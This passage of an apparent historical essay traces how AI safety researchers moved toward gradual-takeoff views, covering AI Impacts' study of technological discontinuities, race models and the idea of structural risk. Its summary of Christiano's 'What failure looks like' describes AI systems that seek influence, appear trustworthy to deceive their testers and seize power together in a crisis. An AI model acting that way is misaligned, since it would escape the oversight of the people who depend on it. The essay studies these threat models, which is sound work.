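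Grace then examined eleven arguments that AGI is an exception. Several are close to those Christiano discussed, and she gave similar replies. She answered the idea of an intelligence explosion by saying that feedback loops are common, but very few run fast and far enough to dominate the world. An advocate would need a reason to expect this loop to be unusual, and she did not know of one.

Another argument is that software is cheap to copy, so once someone has built one AGI, there could soon be millions. Grace compared this with the release of a new audio player. It can spread cheaply to many computers, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse player, and people switch gradually because the one they have already works. Copying can magnify a jump that has already occurred, but she could not see how it would create one.

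Grace also considered whether smooth technical progress could produce a sudden change in value. For example, boats might improve steadily for centuries before one can reach the next island. She replied that people who foresee a large reward will spend heavily to get it. If a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, manufacturers will be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed jumps while value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons partly fit this account, since they were vastly more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same effect.

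The argument from uneven skills is harder to dismiss. To replace a person at a task, a machine has to be good enough at every part of it, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. By the time self-driving cars can handle every situation on the road, they might be extraordinarily good at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become much safer. Grace answered that machines normally assist people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But she admitted that machines cannot assist people with every skill, since a human driver cannot make use of a computer's fast reactions if the computer steers badly.

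Grace concluded that AI Impacts had found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open, knowing that many thinkers disagreed. She wrote that the answer matters because one party would arguably need a large discontinuity to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If this is right, smooth progress makes a single winner unlikely, and the turn to gradual takeoff would lead almost directly to concern about many competing actors.

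Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the older case for a jump in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) by distinguishing the *sudden emergence* of AGI from an *explosive aftermath*, in which its abilities change abruptly after it has arrived. People had often discussed these together and assumed that one depended on the other. But AI could reach human level through many small steps and then improve explosively once it did most AI research itself. It could also reach that level in one surprising leap and then improve slowly because each further step required a lot of resources. Garfinkel considered sudden emergence less likely than an explosive aftermath.

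In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel questioned the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a research team suddenly has a fully general AI in a world that contains nothing like it. Someone who rejects that scenario can still expect an intelligence explosion later, when many organisations already have capable AI. The interview also covers political instability and the risk that bad values or institutions become permanent. Garfinkel both doubted a sudden jump and took an interest in these broader social risks, but this does not show that either led to the other.

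### Turning a jump into years of progress

Both 2018 essays relied on the claim that large jumps are rare, and the evidence for it was then thin. AI Impacts had begun looking for more evidence in February 2015, and that year offered a bounty for good examples of sudden progress. Various people worked on the study until at least 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019), and the full results came out in April 2020.

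AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains how the researchers measured a jump. They took a series of records, such as the longest bridge in the world at each date, and decided what trend the earlier records followed. They then calculated how early each new record arrived:

size of jump in years = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

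Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump equals 95 years of progress. If earlier progress looked exponential, the researchers compared the new record with an exponential trend instead of a straight line. They called a jump *moderate* if it equalled between 10 and 100 years of progress and *large* if it equalled more. They called it *robust* if they judged that the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

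The first transatlantic telegraph cable is one of the most extreme cases. Before it, messages between New York and London went by sea, which took more than a week on even the fastest ships. The cable, which began working in 1858, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, would take roughly four hours. AI Impacts calculated that this jump in the speed of short messages was equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. The cable failed after about a month. A second one began working eight years later and produced another jump of 1,335 years.

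Much of that number comes from the choice of a short message. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, a ship was still faster than the first cable. AI Impacts also looked at the total data capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress.

The choice of trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

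### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that caused large, robust jumps. They were the *Great Eastern*, the two telegraph cables, the Pyramid of Djoser, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, measured by explosive energy per unit of weight.

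Grace's post and the study's main page both count 63 events but group them differently. The post lists ten events with large robust jumps, five with moderate robust ones, and 48 that departed from an earlier trend by at least ten years but where the trend was too unclear for the jump to be robust. The main page lists ten events with large robust jumps and 53 with smaller or less robust ones. It also counts 88 separate jumps, because one event can break several records. For example, the first non-stop Atlantic flight was a jump both for passengers and for military cargo. The post gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in its summary. The main page gives 38, which fits the published percentages, since the 20 trends with a jump of some kind are 53% of 38 but 54% of 37.

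About a third of the trends, 12 of the 38, had at least one large robust jump. These jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's progress on average, but occurred only about once per trend per thousand years. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Her 2018 essay still described the base rate as "extremely low" when AI Impacts last updated it six weeks later. Both descriptions can be right, because jumps that are very unlikely in any given year can still account for much of a technology's progress over its history. But the finished study made the case for gradual takeoff slightly weaker than it had seemed in 2018. One later reader nevertheless came to think of the result as "almost no discontinuities".

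The study does not show how often technology jumps in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends in which it suspected a jump. The researchers therefore treated their figures as a loose upper limit. But they may also have undercounted jumps, because they examined some trends over short periods and did not count a jump as robust if the early data were poor. For instance, English book prices fell steeply after the invention of printing, but the earlier price trend was too uncertain for them to draw a conclusion.

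The sample was also uneven. Four of the ten events with large robust jumps came from three trends in speed across the Atlantic. Only two trends concerned AI. The best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition, even with AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the boom in deep learning. Both results agree with Christiano's view, but two trends are a small sample, and the image-recognition data covered only a couple of years before AlexNet.

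Where the jumps occurred is more useful to know than their overall rate. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends that measured a product's performance at its main job had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. This gives some support to Christiano's idea that progress is smoothest on the things people are trying hardest to improve.

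The Atlantic records count against it, however. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' first plane could already match the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. But no plane could fly far enough to compete with ships until 1919. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so many years of steady improvement entered the record all at once. People badly wanted to cross the Atlantic quickly, but the record still jumped because planes needed enough range before their speed counted. Grace had thought this kind of threshold unlikely to matter much in her 2018 essay. Anyone who followed both trends could have seen the jump coming, though, so even a real discontinuity need not surprise experts.

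### A smooth race can still have a runaway winner

Grace's suggestion that a decisive strategic advantage requires a large discontinuity is open to doubt, since smooth growth can also produce a very large lead. Suppose that every project's capability doubles in a time *D*, and that the leader is ahead of the next project by a time *L*. The follower is where the leader was *L* ago, and since then the leader has doubled its capability *L*/*D* times. So the leader is ahead by a factor of

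2^(L/D)

| Leader's head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The result depends on whether the head start stays the same length as progress speeds up. If rivals also copy the leader faster, *L* shrinks along with *D* and the factor stays the same.

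Kokotajlo used this kind of reasoning in 2019 to argue that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. He suggested that a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world during the industrial era. Christiano had described slow takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Technology projects already get this far ahead of their competitors, so an AI project might too.

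Kokotajlo responded to the problem of copying by arguing that secrets would not leak 10 or 100 times faster just because research had sped up. Better technology helps spies, but some espionage depends on people who spend years working their way up inside a rival organisation. He therefore expected *L* to shrink more slowly than *D*. He also thought a large group of competitors would struggle to keep secrets from the leader, because the more people know something, the more likely one of them is to leak or sell it.

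Christiano's objection, like his 2014 dissent, was economic. A company that keeps its technology to itself earns less, so it buys less computing power and falls behind competitors that trade with each other. Kokotajlo pointed out that investors can support a project for years without profits, as Google's parent company had done with the AI laboratory DeepMind. Christiano thought this would stop working in an economy that was growing extremely fast. If the economy doubles every year, a fixed fortune falls to an eighth of its original share of the economy in three years, and an investor who could afford the leading project at the start can no longer fund it.

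Kokotajlo largely accepted this point about companies, but Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a company could get around it by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked this idea, and added that a government could also get around it by taxing the whole booming economy and spending the money on one secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as growth accelerated. By the end of the exchange, they mainly disagreed about whether a private project could do the same.

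A researcher could therefore accept the 2018 essays without expecting many comparable AI systems. That expectation also requires beliefs about trade, secrecy and the role of governments. Christiano had held such beliefs since at least 2014, and they probably shaped the stories of gradual loss of control he published in 2019 as much as his views on continuity did. Kokotajlo accepted that progress might be gradual, and this made him more interested in who would win.

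### How far the view had spread

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI safety researchers changed their minds about takeoff. When Christiano published his essay, he wrote that many people in the AI safety community strongly disagreed with him. Over the next few years, opponents came to feel that they had to answer his position. A question on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, was titled *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* This suggests that at least some readers thought the two essays had gone largely unanswered, but it doesn't show how many agreed with them.

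The interviews AI Impacts conducted in 2019 and wrote up in 2020 come closer to direct evidence. All the researchers interviewed seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity, and several said that gradual progress would give people time to fix problems as they appeared. But AI Impacts had looked for people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety, and it spoke to only a handful, including Christiano and Hanson, the two best-known defenders of gradual takeoff. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence of what the field as a whole expected.

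In 2016, Grace helped to run a large survey of machine-learning researchers, which included a question about how quickly technology would advance after AI reached human level. That question covers what Garfinkel called the aftermath, but not whether weaker AI will transform the world first, and most respondents did not work on AI safety. Testing the takeoff explanation properly would require asking the same safety researchers about continuity, and about what they were working on, both before 2018 and a few years later. No such survey appears to exist, so the evidence that people changed their minds comes from what a few of them wrote about themselves.

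## Structural risk and stories of gradual loss of control, 2018 and 2019

Several works on structural risk and gradual loss of control appeared between August 2018 and May 2019, within fifteen months after the two essays on gradual takeoff. That order is consistent with the turn to gradual takeoff having prompted the works, but most of their authors gave other reasons for studying competition and incentives.

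### A research agenda that left takeoff open

Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018 to introduce researchers to a field that barely existed. He used "AI safety" for the technical question of how to build AI, and "AI governance" for the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. The agenda's first draft dates from July 2017, seven months before the essays by Christiano and Grace. Also in 2017, Dafoe warned at a conference in Boston that superhuman AI could profoundly destabilise international politics.

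The agenda names four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove.
- AI could give a great power a strong reason to strike first, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
- People could build AI that outperforms humans at most things but does not fully share human values.
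- Competition could wear away what people care about, because each actor must keep choosing between its own values and whatever brings more power or wealth.

The last of these is close to Alexander's multipolar trap. Only the third is about misaligned AI, and Dafoe thought a race between laboratories or countries would make it much more likely, since safety measures take time and money. He treated all four as *negative externalities*, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, so he thought the right institutions might be nearly enough to deal with them. Without such institutions, he thought little short of a technical miracle would work.

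Dafoe defined a technology race as one in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains, so competitors have strong incentives to give up safety, openness or democratic control. He cited the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and asked whether a race always becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. It does in their model if the teams know one another's capabilities, but Dafoe also pointed to an economic model in which racers compete hardest when they are far apart. If close races are the dangerous ones, he wrote, leaders should arguably stop their technology from spreading. Doing so would help one project pull away from the rest.

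He also compared four kinds of international body that might prevent a race. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would check whether countries met them and authorise sanctions against those that did not. A third would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology.

Dafoe treated takeoff as an open question. He put it first among the agenda's technical topics because the answer decides whether some of the other research is worth doing. If most of the important capabilities arrive at one explosive moment, there is little point in studying which kinds of AI will come first. To that extent his reasoning fits the takeoff explanation, since gradual progress would make part of his agenda more useful.

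He listed several ways in which progress could be sudden. One involves inputs that are useless without each other. Suppose that progress depends on three inputs, such as computing power, data and algorithms, and is only as good as the worst of them:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0. A breakthrough that raises X to 1 then raises progress to 1 as well. If Y had also been 0, the same breakthrough would have left progress at 0. For the opposing view, Dafoe cited Hanson and both February essays, and observed that AI progress had tended to be gradual, uneven and spread across many places. He did not choose between the two views.

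To show why governance is urgent, he used a scenario of sudden progress, in which a leading laboratory realises that with one big push it could develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or perhaps AI research itself. His worry about races therefore covers a sudden, local takeoff as well as a gradual one. He did tie one structural problem to slow progress, writing that if other kinds of transformative AI are many decades away, countries might compete to please investors by cutting taxes and neglecting welfare.

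The agenda also contains an early version of the idea of structural risk. Dafoe contrasted accidents, which come from a particular AI system, with "AI systemic risks", which emerge from many agents that compete and cooperate. He called this perspective relatively neglected. In his example, AI makes nuclear war more likely without misuse or malfunction, because it changes the military balance before countries can develop the understanding and norms to cope.

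### Services instead of a single agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the single-system focus more directly. Researchers had usually pictured superintelligence as a rational agent with a goal, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler thought recent AI systems were quite unlike minds. He proposed studying instead how developers produce such systems, what tasks the systems perform, and how much human work they could take over step by step.

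He called his model Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, translates a document and stops, whereas an AGI agent would keep pursuing open-ended goals. A large enough collection of services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence. Some services might be agents, but Drexler considered agents one class of product among others and did not think progress depended on them.

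An obvious objection is that some customers would pay for an open-ended agent, such as one that earns them as much money as possible. Developers also went on to build general-purpose models, whereas some readers had taken Drexler to mean a separate system for each task.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised the 210-page report in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. In Shah's account, people would eventually automate AI research too. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and an intelligence explosion could happen before anyone had built a single general agent. Drexler's model therefore allows very fast progress but drops the assumption that the explosion takes place inside one agent.

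He drew this conclusion from the way people were already developing AI, so his report is better evidence for a common cause (progress in machine learning) than for the takeoff explanation. A world of services might be multipolar, with many providers competing to sell them, but one company might also own them all.

### Between accident and misuse

The term "structural" entered the discussion of AI risk on 11 February 2019, when Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science.

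Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts usually divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. They thought both categories useful but too narrow, because they direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Governments then concentrate on punishing the user or improving the system, when intervening earlier might achieve more.

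Their main illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. European railway timetables interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and completely. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though many of the decisions behind it were defensive. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can contribute to a disaster even when it works as its designers intended and nobody misuses it.

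Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the perspectives by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. People who analyse misuse or accidents look for an individual, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made harm much less likely. Those who take the structural perspective assume that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

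AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. The clearest case is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI let a country analyse sensor data well enough to find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival would have to worry about losing them in a surprise attack. In a crisis, it would feel pressure to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A war that began this way might involve no AI in the fighting, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were unsure how plausible this scenario is. They made similar arguments about computer networks, which states may feel they must penetrate before a rival penetrates theirs, and about monopoly, unemployment and the loss of privacy.

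Structure can also affect how people build and use AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash a simple accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives.

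Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no comparable authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former American defence official, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. So even a government that takes the risk of accidents seriously may deploy such weapons.

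The article never mentions takeoff. Its evidence comes from international relations and from AI systems that already existed. Its authors wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion because they study how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides introducing the field that June, Dafoe (2019) described AI as a general-purpose technology that transforms economic, social and military processes. This is what the independent-growth account predicts.

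Dafoe knew of both 2018 essays, since his agenda had cited them, but the Lawfare article does not discuss takeoff. He may have left the subject out because it would have meant little to Lawfare's readers. But the argument works without it, and he had drafted the agenda in 2017, before either essay appeared. The article comes closest to takeoff in a question about whether a technology makes competition *appear* winner-take-all. Competition could appear that way to people who expect the first advanced AI to bring decisive power, so belief in a local takeoff can itself be a structural cause of risk.

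### A perspective or a category

Three years later, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, tried to clear up what the term covers. Other writers had started to use it in different senses, which matters to anyone asking what share of existential risk from AI is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone thought this question makes no sense if structure is a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had intended, because people can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse, from that perspective. They suggested asking instead how important incentives are as a cause of a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it.

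They still found it useful to group some risks. In their first group, incentives make AI more dangerous. For example, researchers who need publications may release language models that other people then use to spread misinformation. In the second group, AI contributes to a harm that need not involve AI directly, such as nuclear war.

The first group also includes "slow takeoff AI alignment failure stories", in which competent and well-meaning people hand control to AI because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. Clarke and Whittlestone gave two of Christiano's stories, from 2019 and 2021, as examples. So by 2022, writers on structural risk had connected it with gradual takeoff, but they used these stories to illustrate a concept that its inventors had developed without them.

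A commenter objected even to Clarke and Whittlestone's limited use of the word "accident". The commenter argued that the Uber engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe, so they had chosen appearance over safety. The commenter later suggested a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. This scale is more precise about what people knew, but it is still a way of judging individuals and does little to explain what made the bad choice attractive.

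The post's author replied that they had come to doubt the category was much help and thought it mostly added unnecessary or confusing abstraction. Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. A risk might count as structural if it is "mostly" about incentives, but nobody has a clear way to measure that.

If structure is a perspective, a work about misaligned AI can also be structural, so the amount of structural work in any year depends partly on how broadly one applies the term. Christiano's 2019 story is the most important borderline case.

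### Getting what people can measure

Christiano (2019) posted *What failure looks like* on 17 March, about a year after "Takeoff speeds". The essay describes in two parts what might happen if people fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. With this story, he tried to replace the popular image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly takes over.

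The first part depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he has reached a good decision. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning will widen the gap because it can test enormous numbers of strategies against a measurable target.

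People will respond by choosing measurements that stand in for what they want. These may work well at first and later stop reflecting the real goal. Companies use profit to measure the value they give customers, but a powerful enough AI may find it can make more money by manipulating customers and regulators. A police force that tries to reduce complaints may end up suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Investors may want to use their profits to improve the world, but their advisers may become better at making them feel influential than at giving them influence.

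For a while, people notice these problems and correct them with better measurements or new rules. As the economy becomes more complicated, they need AI to design the corrections, and that AI also works towards something measurable. Some countries may try to slow the process, but they quickly fall behind others in wealth and military power. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, and reformers win support without knowing what to change. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because many people really are getting richer and the change looks like ordinary lobbying. Humans gradually lose the ability to direct their society, perhaps without ever agreeing that it has happened.

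### Systems that fail together

The second part is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers train a system by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, because good performance leads people to use and trust it. Training therefore cannot easily separate such a system from one that pursues the goals its developers intended.

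Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They might be common, because many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to benefit from deception. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

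Even a few could matter because systems that seek influence tend to get more of it. Suppose they begin with 1% of all the influence that AI systems have, and that each year their influence grows by half relative to that of the others. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 99. After *t* years it is

1.5^t / 99

The ratio passes 1 during the twelfth year, so influence-seekers then have more than half of the total. Testing can stop this only if the testers understand more than the systems they test. Otherwise, the testers reward whichever systems are best at seeming trustworthy. Humans would eventually need AI to do the testing, and that AI might also seek influence.

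At first, influence-seekers make themselves useful, since that is the best way to gain power. Now and then one fails badly; an automated company might run off with its customers' money, for example. People understand the general danger but cannot tell how large it is, and replacing the systems would be expensive. If people handle every small failure successfully, they may never experience a medium-sized one that persuades them to act.

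In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on AI that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. The systems' incentives then change, because each can gain more by seizing power in the confusion than by continuing to behave as intended. Christiano expected the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, their failures disturb others, and the problem spreads. Unlike survivors of an ordinary disaster, the survivors would share the world with powerful systems they could not get rid of. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

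A commenter doubted that the systems would turn on humans together. Those with the most influence would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another. The commenter pointed out that the leaders of every country could launch coups at the same time, but they do not. Another reader replied that such failures need little coordination, and gave the example of China in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders became warlords around the same time. The first commenter thought the outcome depended on how powerful each system was. Coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy among systems about as powerful as countries.

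### Where structure ends and misalignment begins

The first part of the story has a structural element. If one company finds that its AI manipulates customers and switches it off, competitors can take over its business and the outcome may be much the same. A cautious country also falls behind its rivals. But the competition is this harmful only because nobody knows how to train AI for goals that are hard to measure. If developers could do that cheaply, companies could compete by offering AI that really helped people. Christiano's main remedy was therefore still technical.

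The second part contains more ordinary misalignment, since the systems pursue goals their makers never intended. Its structural element is the economy's dependence on these systems, which no single company or government can end. Christiano noted that influence-seeking patterns could also spread through an economy of interacting agents as engineers try to build better automated companies. In that case there might be no single program to fix.

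Readers suggested several dangers that Christiano had left out. In one, AI companies merge because their systems can coordinate far better than human employees. Some countries forbid these mergers for safety reasons, while others allow them in order to gain an advantage, and one AI eventually runs a whole economy and takes over the world. In this scenario, competition between many actors leads to a single winner. Christiano treated it as making the problems he described worse, and said he had chosen a more ordinary setting so that people could separate the basic risk from aggravating factors such as war or fast takeoff.

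He connected the story to takeoff himself, near the start of the essay. He wrote that the story "envisions reasonably broad deployment of AI", which becomes less likely as takeoff becomes faster. If takeoff was fast enough, he expected something more like the popular image, but he thought the basic problems would be much the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world".

In the comments, Christiano wrote that dangerous AI would probably come only shortly before an extreme acceleration in technology, so the gradual loss of control could look brief to an outsider. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on this period because it was the last in which people could still prevent disaster.

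Shulman objected that the essay made readers think AI would never use force. Christiano agreed that the outcome of the second part includes AI control of the military, but he expected humans to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity. Shulman also thought the intermediate stages were unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to improve the rest, and people who had lost the power to correct mistakes would soon lose everything else.

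Of the works from these two years, *What failure looks like* comes closest to what the takeoff explanation predicts. In it, a leading defender of gradual takeoff wrote about competition among many actors and said that his setting depended on takeoff being slow enough. But he had long doubted a local takeoff, said none of his concerns were new, and kept working on intent alignment. His view of takeoff changed how he described alignment failure, but not the problem he wanted to solve.

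### What contemporaries thought had changed

Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (January 2019) distinguished at least six arguments for working on AI safety. In the oldest, which he traced to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and seizes control. In another, which he credited to Christiano, AI systems become the world's main economic actors, and any company or country that slows down to align its own systems loses to those that do not. Christiano's argument about competition was already circulating two months before *What failure looks like*.

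Ngo added that it is much harder to align many AI systems with many people than to align one system with one person. Systems that each do exactly what some person wants may still come into conflict, because those people want different things. This is structural risk without any misaligned AI, but he gives it only a sentence or two. He later decided that four of his arguments were versions of the argument that humans might lose control to a more intelligent "second species". His list is therefore better evidence of how varied the arguments seemed in early 2019 than of how many distinct arguments there were.

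When he described the previous decade in the comments, Ngo thought that a larger share of safety researchers now expected a slow takeoff. He also thought that they paid less attention to self-improvement and more to what would happen as people used more powerful hardware. He gave three possible reasons for shifts like these:

- Newcomers had entered the field because of the original arguments, and then disagreed with them.
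- Some of the original advocates had changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the original advocates, or the advocates had stressed some of their beliefs too much, so that only the emphasis had changed.

Ngo doubted that any one of these could account for everything, and noted that he was a newcomer. Only the second fits the strong form of the takeoff explanation.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the early days, disputed the idea that concern about competition was new. He wrote in reply to Ngo that he and others had been interested in creating a singleton partly because they believed one AI would probably leap ahead, but also because they thought a competitive, multipolar world might lead to unavoidably bad results. His recollection reverses part of the takeoff explanation, because it makes fear of structural risk a reason for the focus on a single system. It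 is one person's memory, but it agrees with what Yudkowsky had written in 2008 and Alexander in 2014.

Another commenter credited progress in AI itself, because successes in narrow tasks had made it seem that developers could directly build every ability needed for superintelligence. If an AI needs five skills to take over the world instead of five hundred, nobody has to assume that it will acquire most of them by improving itself. This explains why people talked less about explosive self-improvement without assuming that anyone had refuted it, and it supports the common-cause account.

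Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, published that May, was the most deliberate attempt to describe the change. Besides the arguments of Christiano and Grace, he examined three risks that did not involve misalignment: people might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, and competition might erode human values. He noted that none of these risks depends crucially on a jump, that their advocates had worked them out in less detail than the older arguments, and that they would rarely threaten humanity's existence.

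If he was right about this last point, anyone who stopped expecting a jump in AI capabilities and turned to structural risk would also have had to accept a weaker case for expecting extinction, or find a stronger structural argument than those available. A commenter added that it was unclear why these dangers were specific to AI, since other important technologies might cause them too.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the field's basic assumptions changed less than some observers claimed. In its account, the field only lost confidence in a sudden jump. Takeoff could still be continuous but very fast, and most of the older worries about losing control to AI could still apply.

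The people who wrote these works also knew each other. Adamczewski wrote his essay in the governance programme that Dafoe directed, and thanked Drexler, Ngo, Shah and Zwetsloot. Dafoe thanked Grace, Garfinkel and Yudkowsky, among many others, in his agenda. Arguments about takeoff could therefore have influenced works that never mention them. Dafoe's ideas about races and institutions could also have influenced the arguments about takeoff, since he had been circulating those ideas before the 2018 essays came out.

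## Failures with no single culprit: the debate of 2021

In March 2021, Critch published several stories in which AI causes human extinction although no single person or system is to blame. His reasons for writing them are clearest in a post for AI researchers from four months earlier, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). In it, he gave ten research areas scores out of ten for how much he thought they would help humanity survive and for how neglected they were. He used *existential safety* to mean preventing risks from AI that are about as bad as human extinction, or worse, and treated alignment as a separate goal.

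| Research area | People / AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | none / one | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | none / one | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | none / several | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | one / one | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
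| Reducing side effects | one / one | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | one / one | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | one / one | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | several / one | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | several / one | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | several / several | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch called the marks entirely subjective. He thought research areas involving more people and systems tended to be more important and more neglected, though there were exceptions. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems to interact by rewarding them, got only 2 for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast machines, and worried that machines that cooperate well might leave humans out. Interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions, got 8, partly because institutions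 that rely on AI need to understand one another before they can cooperate.

Critch gave preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, a score of 1. He argued that companies will fund it themselves because they need it to sell products. He extended this argument to most alignment research, which he thought would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

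This argument depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Critch thought they wait until a system is reliable enough, almost regardless of its other qualities. Christiano suggested in the comments that they weigh reliability against qualities such as speed. Suppose reliability and speed both start at 0 and rise by one point a year. A company that requires 5 points of reliability releases its product after five years, and so does a company that requires 10 points in total. If research then doubles the rate at which reliability improves, the first company releases after two and a half years, with reliability still at 5. The second releases after three years and four months, with reliability at 6.7. So safety research brings the release forward on both assumptions, but makes the released product safer only on Christiano's. Critch later remarked that much of the information about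 company policies is confidential.

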